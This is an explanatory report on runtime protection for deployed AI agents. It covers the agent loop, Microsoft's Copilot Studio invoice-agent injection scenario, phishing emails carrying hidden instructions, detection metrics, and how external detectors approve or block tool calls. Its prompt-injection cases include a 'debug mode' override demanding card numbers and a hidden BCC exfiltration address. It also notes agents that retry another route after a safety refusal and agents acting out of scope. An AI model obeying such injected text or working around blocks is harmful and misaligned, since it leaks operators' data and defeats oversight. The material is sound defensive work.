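# Runtime protection and external threat detection for deployed AI agents: what they cover and how to design their alerts

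## Deployed agents, how they are attacked, and the terms of security monitoring

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions over several steps towards a goal. It can send an email, query a database or change a file, whereas a model without such connections can only return text. Runtime protection checks an agent's inputs, actions and results while it is working, and can record or stop them. External threat detection is runtime protection carried out by a security system separate from the agent platform.

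Companies now run agents on live mailboxes, customer records and internal documents, often with nobody watching each step. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on software built around large language models (LLMs), argues that better models and more testing will never make such systems immune to attack or failure. Operators should therefore expect both during normal operation and monitor for them after deployment.

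### The agent loop

The software around the model, which plans steps, runs functions and passes the results back, is the orchestrator. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how it works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents follow much the same cycle:

1. A user's prompt arrives, or an event such as a new email sets the agent going. The orchestrator joins this message to the agent's standing instructions and a list of the available tools, and sends everything to the model.
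2. The model returns a final answer, or else a tool call: a request to run a function, such as sending an email or querying a database, with the values to run it on.
3. The orchestrator runs the function and adds the result to the end of the text it sent before.
4. The orchestrator sends the longer text to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model returns an answer with no tool call in it.

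Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives the example of an agent asked to fix failing software tests. The agent runs the tests, and three fail. It reads two files, edits one and runs the tests again. When all three pass, it writes a closing message. A person typed one sentence, and the model chose every later step based on the result of the previous one.

GitHub's *The agent loop* explains that each pass through the loop is a single call to the model, which receives the whole history: the instructions, the user's message, and all earlier tool calls and results. Text from the second tool result is therefore still in the input at the twentieth step, unless the software has shortened the history, as Codex does in long conversations. Bolin mentions runs with hundreds of tool calls in answer to one message.

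The loop can start without a user typing anything. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building agents, an author can set an event trigger, such as a new file or a change to a database. According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, the event produces a payload, in plain text or structured data, which reaches the agent as a message. The payload can include both information about the event and instructions for handling it, and the agent acts on both. Microsoft's *Generative orchestration* describes how a planner driven by a language model then turns the message into an ordered list of steps. The planner can choose only from the tools and knowledge sources the author has connected, but the content of each message influences what the agent does with them.

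### Prompt injection and the invoice agent

Prompt injection is text that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions. It works because a model receives its instructions and the content it reads as one long text. Codex attaches a role to each part of that text to indicate how much weight the part should have, but these labels do not solve the problem. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) attributes prompt injection to the model's inability to reliably distinguish authoritative instructions from untrusted content.

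In a direct injection, the attacker writes to the agent. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a message telling a financial agent that it is now in debug mode and must print the last ten credit card numbers it processed. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, a document, an email or the result of a tool call. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that this attacker needs no access to the conversation between user and agent, only somewhere to leave text where the agent will find it. Microsoft calls direct injections user prompt injection attacks (UPIA) and indirect ones cross prompt injection attacks (XPIA).

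In January 2026, Microsoft's security researchers published a scenario that shows an indirect injection from start to finish. A company has built a finance agent in Copilot Studio, and every email to the company's invoice mailbox triggers it. One tool creates or updates records in the company's customer database with the payment details from the email, and another sends the sender a confirmation. The agent also answers questions about payment terms and refunds, using the company's finance policy file as a knowledge source. It is instructed to handle only invoice data and basic finance questions.

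An outsider now sends an email that looks like an invoice but contains a hidden instruction to search the knowledge base for sensitive information unrelated to the invoice and send the results to the attacker's mailbox. The orchestrator can mistake this for a valid request and add a knowledge search to its plan, followed by an email containing the results. The standing instruction to deal only with invoices is a weak barrier because it is also text that the model weighs against other text.

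Every step of this plan passes an access check, which only tests whether an account may perform an operation. An invoice mailbox has to accept mail from strangers. The agent may search its knowledge base because its job includes answering finance questions, and it may write to people outside the company because suppliers expect a confirmation. Restricting the agent to replying to the original sender would not stop the theft if the attacker wrote from the mailbox where the data is to go. The credentials are also genuine. Microsoft's documentation requires an agent that runs on its own to use its author's credentials for every trigger and action that needs authentication, so the connected systems receive requests with the authority of the employee who built it. The researchers describe such behaviour as "entirely within the agent's allowed permissions".

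Restricting the agent's tools does not solve the problem either. *AttriGuard* (2026), a paper on defences against indirect injection, notes that this does not help when the attacker's task uses the same tools as the user's. The invoice agent, for example, needs both search and email for its legitimate work. Sorting actions by risk has a similar limitation. Microsoft advises agent authors to keep payments and deletions in fixed, rule-based flows or behind a confirmation, and to leave most information lookups to the AI. This advice is reasonable, but the attack on the invoice agent begins with a lookup, the kind of action that is mostly left to the AI.

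Narrow permissions still limit the damage. If an agent's knowledge base holds only a finance policy, a thief can steal very little, but the potential loss grows with whatever else the agent's builder connects. In another of Microsoft's scenarios, an employee exploits the agent's wider permissions by planting instructions in a shared document. The agent opens a file of transactions that the employee has no right to read, then tries to email the contents out of the company.

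A hostile run differs from an honest one in how its steps connect. In Microsoft's scenario, an email from a stranger causes a search that no invoice calls for, and the results go to the stranger. To catch this, a detector needs the email, the plan and the proposed action together. A webhook, which is an automatic message, sends all three to Microsoft's Defender security product before the search runs, so Defender can block it.

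### From scenario to practice

The invoice agent is a constructed example, but similar attacks have appeared in real email. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes messages that the security company Barracuda analysed in October. One was an invoice email with hidden instructions for the AI summarising it to add a false priority action to change a vendor's payment details, so that an employee would wire money to the attacker. The senders hid such instructions in HTML comments, invisible text, encoded data and zero-width characters. Barracuda did not say how widespread the emails were, and Mascellino does not report how many assistants followed the instructions.

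*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that another security company, Sublime Security, observed later the same month. It was aimed mostly at financial controllers. The emails carried invoices for about $88,000, invented reply chains and a discount about to expire, all meant for the human reader. They also contained a second text meant for any agent reading the mailbox, set in white one-pixel type and written in a range of Unicode characters that do not show on screen.

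Prompt injections can come from a commercial service that the agent's owner chose to use, not only from criminals. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the Chinese cloud company says it will stop sending AI agents prompts that seek local data, which it had done as part of its anti-abuse measures.

Such instructions succeed far less often against recent models than against earlier ones. The *Systematic Survey* cites two benchmarks, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, in which attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time across the leading models tested, and an evaluation of commercially used coding agents that found rates of 50% to 80%. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had the lowest attack success rate up to then on a test by the security firm Gray Swan. Claude Opus 5 had an even lower rate, which The Decoder's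 *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives as 2.0% after 15 attempts, compared with 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 5.5% for the older Opus 4.8. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios with browser agents.

These tests differ too much to form a single trend line, but the improvement is real, and a company that can choose its model should take it into account. Monitoring is still useful. Zero successes in 129 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval), and that limit applies only if the trials resemble what attackers will send. Attackers can also make any number of attempts on a mailbox open to the public, at almost no cost. Many companies will run older or cheaper models, on platforms other than the one where no attacks succeeded. OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

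### Harm without an attacker

An agent can do damage even when nobody is attacking it, by taking a risky route to a legitimate goal. Suppose an honest supplier's invoice shows a different bank account from the one on file. An invoice agent with permission to update records might overwrite the old number because that is the quickest way to complete the record, whereas a careful clerk would phone the supplier first. An agent may also take a risky route when something blocks it. According to Anthropic's documentation, when the platform refuses a tool call, the model receives the refusal as the tool's result and typically tries a different approach. Trying another approach is useful when a file has moved, but much less so when a safety rule caused the refusal.

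Deployed agents can also fail without an attacker. The fourteen categories of threat listed by Zhang and colleagues include problems of this kind, such as endless loops, bursts of expensive tool calls, and behaviour that drifts as the inputs change over time. Microsoft warns that a trigger's payload may contain sensitive information, which the agent then copies elsewhere, for instance when it turns incoming emails into database rows. A detector that looks only for hostile text will miss all of these failures because they involve none.

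### The terms of security monitoring

Large organisations already have a security operations centre (SOC), a team that receives and investigates security alerts. Much of the team's information comes from a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects logs from many sources and searches them for threats. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software watches the processes on a computer for signs of attack.

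Zhang and colleagues model agent monitoring on EDR, but they explain that existing tools fall short because conventional software tends to fail with explicit symptoms that match known signatures, while a language model's failures are implicit and depend on context. In the invoice case, no strange program starts on the company's computers, and the mail log shows another message from a legitimate account.

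Monitoring produces detections, alerts and incidents, which are easy to confuse. A detection is a detector's finding that something is suspicious, whether or not anyone is told about it. An alert is a detection shown to a security team. An incident is a group of related alerts that the team investigates as one case, though people also use the word for the harmful event itself. If an attacker sends the hostile invoice to the agent five times, a detector may make five detections. The SOC might receive two of them as alerts and handle both as one incident. An alert can also report something already dealt with. In Microsoft's scenario, Defender blocks the knowledge search and the security team still receives an alert, marked as informational.

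Judging a detector requires counting its hits and mistakes. The table shows invented figures for a detector that examines 1,000 emails to the invoice agent, 50 of them hostile.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hostile emails | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless emails | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Research papers often call it recall or the true-positive rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags, here 19 of 950, or 2%. Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be real threats. If every flagged email becomes an alert, precision is 45 of 64, or about 70%.

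In this example, 30% of the alerts are false even though the false-alarm rate is 2%, because the false-alarm rate is a percentage of all harmless emails, not of all alerts. An analyst in the SOC sees only the 64 flagged emails, so precision describes their daily work better than the false-alarm rate does. With the same detector, precision falls as hostile emails become rarer.

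## What runtime protection covers beyond the model

A company needs to know what runtime protection covers before asking how accurate it is, because a detection rate describes only the events that reach the detector. A detector that scans every email to the invoice agent might catch 90% of the hostile ones and still miss a theft that starts in a shared file it never scans.

### The definition and its boundaries

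Runtime protection consists of checks that run while an agent is working on a task. Each check examines something the agent has received, is about to do or has just got back from a tool, early enough for a finding to affect the outcome. The check can either stop the action or leave a record that lets someone step in.

The last condition allows some delay. Microsoft separates real-time protection, which can block an action before it happens, from near-real-time detection, which raises alerts from agents' activity records. Both meet the definition, unlike a review of last month's logs, because even an alert about step three of a forty-step run gives an analyst a chance to stop the rest.

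Runtime protection can consist of checks at specific points. For agents on employees' computers, such as coding assistants, Microsoft describes each Defender scan as a fast check at one of three points in the agent's loop "rather than continuous monitoring of the agent process". If an approved tool call starts a script, Defender scans the call and later the output, but EDR software has to monitor what the script does in between.

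Product descriptions often conflate runtime protection with other safeguards that overlap with it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the model that has to refuse is also reading the attacker's instructions. By the time the invoice agent plans its search of the knowledge base, that safeguard has already failed. A runtime check then reviews the plan from outside the model.

*Control 1.8*, a guide to agent security for financial firms, describes a five-position slider in Copilot Studio that sets how strictly a content filter screens an agent's responses for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. A list of customers' bank details fits none of those categories, so even the strictest setting isn't designed to block it. The guide counts the filter as part of runtime protection, which is accurate in that it works while the agent is running. But the filter needs separate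 treatment because it screens only what the agent writes, and an agent can do serious damage through its actions even when its replies are inoffensive.

Testing before release includes red teaming, in which friendly testers attack the system. Zhang and colleagues consider red teaming necessary but "episodic and anticipatory". It covers only the attacks the testers thought of, against the agent as it was at the time. After release, strangers keep sending the agent new text, and its documents and tools change.

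Configuration review, which vendors call posture management, examines an agent's settings instead of its behaviour. Microsoft provides ready-made queries for checking settings such as authentication, access control, tools and knowledge sources. A review can show that an agent is able to email anyone, but not that it is currently emailing an attacker. If a review finds a permission the agent doesn't need, removing it ends the associated risk for good, whereas a detector would have to catch every attempt to exploit it.

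Access and data-loss rules act during the run, but they check fixed conditions: which account is making the request, which connector it uses, where the data is going, or whether the text contains something shaped like a card number. They are fast and predictable, and they are the better tool when a rule can separate good actions from bad ones. No such rule exists for the invoice agent, where the theft passes every access check.

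### Monitoring the whole system

Zhang and colleagues divide the agent loop into eight stages: (1) the user's prompt, (2) the list of available tools, (3) the combined text sent to the model, (4) the model's plan, (5) the tool calls, (6) the final prompt containing their results, (7) the answer, and (8) its delivery. The orchestrator often fetches the tool list through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. The paper adds a step 3*, in which the agent draws on stored documents or its own memory.

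Three of the paper's fourteen threat categories concern the model or its writing, and matter just as much for a chatbot with no tools: recovering training data from a model's answers, copying a model through mass queries, and stripping watermarks from generated text. The other eleven can change what an agent does or what it gives away:

- Prompt injection and adversarial inputs both arrive in what the agent reads. Adversarial inputs are texts or images disguised to slip past filters, for example with invisible characters.
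- Response manipulation steers the agent gradually, over many turns or through planted memories.
- Live data poisoning corrupts the documents or user ratings that an agent learns from, while live model poisoning alters or replaces the model itself.
- Denial of service overwhelms the agent with oversized requests or endless work.
- Sensitive data can leak to outsiders, or one customer's data can turn up in another customer's session (cross-context disclosure).
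- Drift and misinformation can arise with or without an attacker.
- Misuse includes tricking an agent into using a powerful tool that its builder should never have connected.

Watching all the stages together helps because a single attack leaves faint traces in several of them. In one of the paper's examples, an agent summarises a page of product reviews. Hidden text on the page claims that the user has authorised a tip to the page's creator and tells the agent to call the payment tool. If the page and the payment are checked separately, the first check finds an odd sentence and the second finds normal use of an approved tool. The evidence is much stronger when a detector can connect the payment to the page and to the user's request, which was only for a summary.

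Zhang and colleagues criticise guardrails (input and output filters and policy checks) for lacking this connected view. By that standard, some commercial runtime protection is also a guardrail, including a scan that checks one prompt or tool result at a time. The Copilot Studio webhook comes closer to that view, since Microsoft sends Defender the outputs of earlier steps along with the proposed action.

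After an incident, connected records also let investigators trace a bad payment back to the page that caused it. Investigators can then disable the tool or start filtering similar text. If the fault is in the model, they can restore an earlier version.

The paper reports no tests. It lists dozens of signs to monitor but gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate for any of them, and its thresholds, such as 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per request, are only examples. Most companies cannot monitor some of these signs. For example, the paper suggests tracking the model's internal vectors to notice a conversation drifting towards a forbidden request, but a customer of a hosted model normally cannot see them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that closed platforms make rigorous logging infeasible, and they ask cloud providers to expose more.

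They also acknowledge that a legitimate but complicated instruction can be indistinguishable from an attack. Interpreting text usually takes another call to a language model, which slows the agent down, so they propose running fast, fixed checks first and calling the language model only for risky or ambiguous cases.

Monitoring can itself expose sensitive data, a risk the paper lists under data leakage. In its example, an AI travel agent books a flight correctly, but the logging system stores the customer's card number and security code in plain text. A record of everything an agent reads and does is valuable to attackers, so a company has to mask secrets before storing them and control who can open the logs.

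Zhang and colleagues give good reasons to expect that some attacks will get past prevention. Their argument is weakest where it concludes that monitors are needed because models are imperfect, since monitors are imperfect too. Experiments are needed to measure how many of these attacks a monitor would catch.

### Signs of attack

The table lists nine things to monitor, with one attack and one observable sign for each. Most rows adapt examples from Zhang and colleagues. The attack on outbound traffic comes from Microsoft's documentation for local agents. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) names impersonation as a threat to systems with several agents.

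| Watched | Attack | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | A user rewords a forbidden request after each refusal | Several near-copies of a refused request in one session |
| Retrieved documents | Someone adds hidden instructions to a page the agent uses as a source | The page's digital fingerprint changes unexpectedly |
| Tool descriptions | The operator of a connected tool rewrites its description so that the model sends it extra data | The description differs from the version the company approved |
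| Tool calls and results | An email found by a search tells the agent to delete a project folder | A deletion follows a search, and the user asked for no deletion |
| Memory | An attacker plants a false medical record that later distorts a dosage recommendation | A source without the right to change that part of memory writes to it |
| Credentials | A junior user gets the agent to run an administrator's function | A low-privilege user's request leads to a high-privilege tool call |
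| Outbound traffic | Hidden text in project documentation tells a coding agent to post a file of settings and passwords to an outside address | Data goes to an unfamiliar address just after the agent reads the file |
| Host processes | An intruder on the server changes the agent's standing instructions while they are in the computer's memory | A debugging tool attaches to the agent's process |
| Messages between agents | A compromised agent poses as the approvals agent and asks for a payment | The approvals agent's log shows no such message |

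Some of these signs require little judgment. Software can check whether a fingerprint matches, though a change still needs interpretation because people edit documents for honest reasons. Few legitimate programs attach a debugger to a live agent. Software can also count invisible characters, like those in the fake invoices that Sublime Security found, by comparing the raw text with a cleaned-up version.

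Signs that depend on meaning are harder to use. Zhang and colleagues regard commands in a tool's output as strong evidence of an attack because they assume that tools return structured data. That assumption is reasonable for a currency converter, which should return a number. But an email search returns messages between people, and these often contain ordinary requests, such as "please pay by Friday" in an invoice.

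Checks for unusual values have a similar weakness. If a payment tool normally handles sums below $1,000, a check on the amount can catch a vastly larger transfer, which the paper recommends blocking immediately. But it would miss a fraudster who changes only the bank account on a real invoice. To catch that, a detector would have to compare the account with the ones used for earlier payments to the supplier.

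Memory attacks are hard to trace because the harm may come days or weeks after the false record is planted. Zhang and colleagues suggest tagging every answer with the memory entries used to produce it. If a doctor questions a dosage, for example, investigators can then find the false record and every other answer that relied on it.

Researchers have studied these threats unevenly. Hossain and colleagues screened 743 records and kept 85 papers on agent security, published from 2023 to 2025. About 66% of the papers dealt mainly with attacks on an agent's inputs, such as prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). Only four (4.7%) dealt mainly with an agent's actions, including tool misuse and sandbox escape. Papers on attacks outnumbered papers on defences by 3.9 to 1.

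The gap is probably smaller than those figures suggest, because the reviewers recorded only one primary vulnerability per paper. A study of an injection that ends in a harmful tool call could be counted only under inputs. Still, a company that wants to judge tool calls has far less published work to draw on than one that wants to recognise hostile prompts.

### Hard cases

Microsoft's shared-document attack tests the boundary between runtime protection and access control. An employee plants instructions in a document that lead an agent to a file the employee is not allowed to read. The agent opens files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, with the identity of whoever is signed in, so the attack works when a colleague with wider access has the agent process the document. Each access check is correct for the colleague's account, but the employee's instructions determine what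 the agent does with that access. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

In Microsoft's account, Defender blocks the agent's attempt to email the file's contents to a domain the attacker controls. A ban on outside recipients would also have stopped that email, but the attacker is an employee and could have had the file sent to an internal address, which the ban would allow. Runtime protection can stop an internal email like this, provided that the detector can connect the email to the document that prompted it.

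The block also comes after the agent has read the file, and the contents are still in the text it sends to the model at each step. If the run continues, they could leak another way, for instance in the summary the agent was originally writing. Ending the session would be safer than refusing one tool call.

In Microsoft's reconnaissance scenario, a company puts a support chatbot on its public website, with no login, and gives it a knowledge base that includes customer information and internal contacts. A visitor asks a series of careful questions to find out which tools and sources the chatbot has, and can then extract whatever they contain. No single request is clearly harmful. A customer might innocently ask "What can you help me with?" or "Where does that information come from?", so a detector that checks each message alone has little evidence of an attack.

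The definition still covers this case if "something the agent has received" includes the conversation so far. A detector could then look for a run of questions about the chatbot itself, or for unusually broad queries meant to retrieve as many documents as possible, which Zhang and colleagues call retrieval shotgunning. Microsoft reports that Defender detects the probing and blocks the resulting tool calls. Blocking those calls protects the data, but the visitor may still learn a lot from answers the model gives without calling a tool. On a site with no login, the same person can also return the next day as a new visitor with no history.

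Configuration review is a better remedy. An anonymous chatbot rarely needs customer records, and if the company removes them, the reconnaissance leads to very little. Runtime protection is useful here mainly for catching what the review missed.

The definition covers what the agent does regardless of anyone's intentions, so it also includes harm without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues describe a legal agent that cites rulings that no longer stand because a faulty data pipeline refreshed its document index with outdated case law. In another example, an agent summarising a meeting mistakes a sarcastic remark for a formal agreement, emails the summary to a client and saves it to a shared memory, where other agents treat it as fact.

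Checks on index versions and refresh dates could expose the first fault before a lawyer relies on the result. Misread sarcasm is harder to catch, because a second model comparing the summary with the transcript might misread the remark in the same way. Someone who attended the meeting would spot the error in seconds, so it makes sense to ask for their approval before the email goes out.

Products often cover less than the definition does. Microsoft's runtime protection for local agents targets prompt injection, so an agent that deletes the wrong folder through a misunderstanding may not trigger it. Microsoft says its wider service for managed agents also helps protect against unsafe tool use and anomalous execution patterns.

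Such behaviour seems to be common. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a survey by the research firm EMA. The 65% includes any organisation that has seen this happen, whether once or every day, so it does not measure how often agents go wrong.

The simplest hard case is an agent that nobody registered. Suppose an employee installs a coding assistant, gives it their own access to company files and tells no one. The definition of runtime protection covers this assistant, which needs protection as much as any other agent, but no security system receives its prompts or tool calls, so no check runs.

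### Why an inventory comes first

Most AI tools may well be unregistered. *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports on research by Reco, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the problem. The four-in-five figure covers AI tools in general, many of which are presumably not agents. Microsoft, which also sells products to address the problem, wrote in May 2026 that many local and cloud-hosted agents run unmanaged, and called this a new wave of "shadow AI".

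A company needs an inventory of its agents because it cannot connect a detector to an agent it doesn't know about. It also needs the inventory to estimate what share of attacks the detector catches across all its agents. Suppose a company has 300 agents, and 60 of them send their tool calls to a detector that catches 95% of attacks. If attacks fall evenly across the agents, the detector catches 0.2 × 0.95, or 19%, of all attacks. Connecting another 60 agents would double that share, while a perfect detector on the original 60 would raise it only to 20%.

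An inventory also helps people interpret alerts. For a local agent, Defender records the associated device and user, when the agent was first detected, which MCP servers it can use and whether it automatically approves its own actions. Security staff can search for agents on the computers of people with unusually broad access, or trace a path from an agent to sensitive data. An analyst who receives an alert about an unfamiliar agent can see whose it is and what it could reach. A company with limited time can also use the inventory to decide which agents to connect first.

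Microsoft's inventory has one entry for each combination of user, device and type of local agent, so it can show fewer agents than are running. If one person runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in 15 project folders on the same computer, the inventory shows one agent. This keeps the list short, but the 15 projects may hold very different data, and an investigator may still have to find out which project an alert came from.

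### Documented gaps in coverage

Discovering an agent and protecting it at runtime are separate capabilities, and discovery covers far more agents. Microsoft announced in 2026 that Defender could discover more than 20 kinds of local agent on Windows and macOS. Runtime protection started with two, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, with OpenClaw and OpenAI's Codex to follow. In June, Miller (2026) judged in *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint* that the product would help protect "a narrow but important range of AI agents".

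Coverage has grown since then. Local discovery left preview in late October, according to Microsoft's *Now generally available* (2026). In November, Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) announced an extension of runtime protection for local agents on Windows. Microsoft also added agents built on Amazon Bedrock, Google Gemini, Google Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude to the inventory, in preview, for companies that connect those platforms to Agent 365, its service for managing agents. These agents gain only configuration review. A Bedrock agent may appear beside a company's Copilot Studio agents in the inventory, but that does not mean Defender can block both.

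Technical conditions narrow the coverage further. Microsoft's preview documentation for local discovery required Defender's antivirus to run in active mode, which rules out many computers that rely on another company's antivirus. The preview also excluded Microsoft's separate government clouds. *Control 1.8* notes that real-time protection in Copilot Studio works only for agents that use generative orchestration, where a model plans the steps, and not for older "classic" agents. According to the same guide, companies without an Agent 365 licence lose the agent inventory after 1 July 2026.

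Gaps in reporting are harder to notice, because the protection itself keeps working. Defender needs a connector to Microsoft 365 to report what it blocks in Copilot Studio. Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime* explains that if the connector is off, Defender still blocks suspicious actions, but no alerts or incidents appear in its portal. *Control 1.8* adds that even with everything connected, blocked prompts may not consistently appear in the data that analysts search, which Microsoft has acknowledged. An attacker could then try one wording after another without the SOC seeing the attempts. Sending a harmless test injection to one agent of each type is an easy way to check whether the block works and whether the alert arrives.

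## How an external detector approves or blocks a tool call

Copilot Studio can check with an external security system before an agent runs a tool. It sends the detector a description of the planned action, waits up to a second for a response, and then runs the tool or stops. The detector can be Defender, another vendor's product or the customer's own system, because Microsoft publishes the interface for anyone to implement. Other platforms attach detectors through hooks or gateways.

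"Tool call" here covers any tool, topic or knowledge action, and Microsoft's researchers say the check runs before each one. A topic is a conversation flow that the agent's author has laid out in advance. The invoice agent's search of its finance policy counts as a call even though it changes nothing, which is why Defender could stop the theft before the agent had read anything.

### Connecting the detector

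Copilot Studio needs the detector's address, and the detector needs proof that a request comes from the customer's agents. Without that proof, a stranger could send it invented tool calls and learn which ones it blocks. Microsoft's setup instructions take administrators through five steps:

1. Register an application in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity system. Nobody runs this application: it is an identity that Copilot Studio uses when it contacts the detector. Entra gives it a number, the App ID.
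2. Add a federated identity credential. This is a rule under which Entra issues an access token to a caller that matches a stated issuer and subject, so there is no password to steal. The subject contains the company's tenant ID (its identifier in Microsoft's cloud) and the detector's address.
3. Have the detector's provider accept the App ID.
4. In the Power Platform admin center, choose an environment, which is a container for a group of agents and their data. Agree to share data with the provider, then enter the App ID and the detector's address, called the endpoint.
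5. Choose what the agents should do when the detector fails to answer, and save.

Setting up Defender as the detector takes two administrators working in two portals. In Microsoft's procedure, the security administrator sends the endpoint address to the Power Platform administrator, who sends back the App ID.

Guides disagree about how to obtain the subject in the second step. *Control 1.8 — Portal Walkthrough*, a companion to the guide for financial firms, tells administrators to copy the subject from the admin center and never to construct it. Microsoft publishes a template for the subject and a script that fills it in. Pangea's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collectors*, the instructions for connecting the security company CrowdStrike's AIDR product, describes a console that computes the value from the tenant ID and the endpoint. Microsoft's script is the sensible choice, and administrators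 should notice a wrong value quickly because the settings will not save.

When the administrator saves, Copilot Studio tests the connection with a request named `validate` in Microsoft's developer specification. The request carries an access token, a tracing number and an empty body, and a working detector returns a success flag and a status.

Passing this test shows only that the detector is reachable and accepts the token. The detector could still approve every tool call. Palo Alto Networks' *Configure SaaS Agent Security as an External Threat Detection System* provides a test prompt that always triggers a block, so administrators can check that the block reaches the agent. Any company building its own detector would benefit from including a similar prompt.

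### What the detector receives

After setup, Copilot Studio sends an `analyze-tool-execution` request each time an agent is about to use a tool, as the specification requires. Checking every call is much more useful than checking the whole plan once, because the agent may not read a hostile document until the third or fourth step. Microsoft's announcement of the feature described only a single check of the plan before the agent began work.

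Each request has four required parts:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Planner context | The user's message, the planner's stated reason for choosing the tool, recent chat messages and the outputs of earlier tools |
| Tool definition | The tool's identifier, type, name and description, with its input and output parameters |
| Input values | The values the agent wants to give the tool, such as an address or a search query |
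| Conversation metadata | Identifiers for the agent, its environment, the user, the trigger, the conversation, the plan and the current step |

In the planner context, only the user's message is required. The reason, chat history and earlier outputs are optional, so a detector that relies on them needs a rule for requests without them.

The planner's stated reason is helpful but weak evidence, because an attacker may have misled the planner, and a successful injection can produce a plausible reason. For example, if an attacker writes in hidden text that the auditors require a copy of every refund, the planner may report that it is sending the auditors their copy. A detector should therefore check the reason against the user's message.

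A detector can compare tool descriptions with the approved versions to catch tampering. But the request does not contain the tool's code, so the detector can judge the tool only by its name, description and parameters. A tool called "Update supplier" could also send the supplier's details to another company, and the detector might not be able to tell.

More importantly, the specification has no field for the agent's standing instructions, so the detector doesn't receive the invoice agent's rule to stick to invoices and basic finance questions. It can judge whether a knowledge search looks suspicious in general, or whether the email called for it. To judge whether the search falls outside the agent's job, it needs a separate record of each agent's purpose, which the security team can store under the agent's identifier.

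Microsoft's example also contains errors that could mislead developers. The sample request calls the field for earlier results `previousToolOutputs`, while the reference table calls it `previousToolsOutputs`. A detector that checks for only one of these names may miss the earlier results and treat every call as the first in its run. The sample gives two different tools the same identifier, so a detector tested on it could confuse a customer lookup with an outgoing email.

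Microsoft asks developers to build detectors that tolerate unfamiliar fields and new version numbers. A detector that rejects anything unexpected would start returning errors after a harmless update to Copilot Studio. Under the default settings, the agents would then continue without its checks.

### What the detector can answer

The detector's reply has one required field, `blockAction`, which is true or false. The reply can also include a numeric reason code, a written explanation and diagnostic details.

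*Control 1.8* lists "warn" as a third possible decision, but the specification has no such reply. A detector must therefore approve or block a mildly suspicious call, though it can also raise a warning in its own console.

The detector also cannot repair a call. In the BCC example below, the ideal response might be to remove one address and send the email to the customer. According to Pangea's instructions, AIDR can normally redact or transform text, but with Copilot Studio such a rule only produces a report and lets the call through. An administrator who copies a redaction rule from another application could easily assume it still protects the data.

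The user notices nothing when the detector approves a tool call. If the detector blocks the call, the agent immediately stops processing and tells the user that their message was blocked, according to Microsoft's setup instructions. The specification, however, describes the agent as skipping the tool, which could mean that it continues with the rest of the plan. Stopping is safer because an agent that continues may try another way to reach the same goal.

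The invoice agent has no user waiting for a message. If the detector wrongly blocks an honest supplier's invoice, the supplier gets no confirmation and the record may stay incomplete. Copilot Studio logs the block in the agent's activity history. Before turning on blocking, a company that runs agents on triggers should decide who will check that history.

### A hostile address in the BCC field

In an example from Microsoft's specification, a user asks an agent to email the customer, the agent asks which one, and the user names John Doe. A lookup tool returns John Doe's address. The agent then proposes to send an email to that address, with a blind copy to hacker@evil.com that John Doe would not see.

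| Field | Value in the example | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| User message | A request to email the customer | The user wants one recipient and mentions no copy |
| Chat history | The customer is John Doe | The intended recipient has a name |
| Earlier tool output | customer@foobar.com | The address in the "to" field is correct |
| Planner's reason | The user wants to notify the customer | This accounts for the email but not for the copy |
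| Tool definition | An email tool with "to" and "bcc" inputs | The second address is a hidden recipient |
| Input values | customer@foobar.com and hacker@evil.com | The second address appears nowhere else in the request |

The detector returns `blockAction` as true, with reason code 112 and an explanation that the BCC field contains a noncompliant address. The diagnostics list the field and the address.

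A detector could reach this decision with a simple rule that needs only the input values and a list of banned or permitted domains. A list of banned domains would catch evil.com if someone had included it, but a real attacker would probably use an ordinary email service. A list of permitted domains would catch that too, but it would also block mail to every new customer until somebody adds their domain.

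Alternatively, the detector could compare the addresses with the rest of the request. The "to" address came from a customer lookup that matches the user's instruction, but nothing in the request shows where the BCC address came from. This comparison works even if the attacker's domain is new and looks legitimate.

The detector can also miss attacks or mistake legitimate calls for attacks. For example, some sales teams send a blind copy of every email to an archive. If the agent's author put the archive's address in the standing instructions, the detector would not receive those instructions, and the address would look as unexplained as the hacker's. The security team would have to add the archive's address to a list of known addresses.

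Approving a malicious call is more dangerous than blocking a legitimate one. In an indirect injection, the attacker's address may well appear earlier in the request, inside the document or email that carried the hidden instruction. A detector that only checks whether an address has appeared before would approve it, so the detector must also consider where the address came from. A customer's address returned by a customer lookup is more trustworthy than an extra recipient named in a supplier's email.

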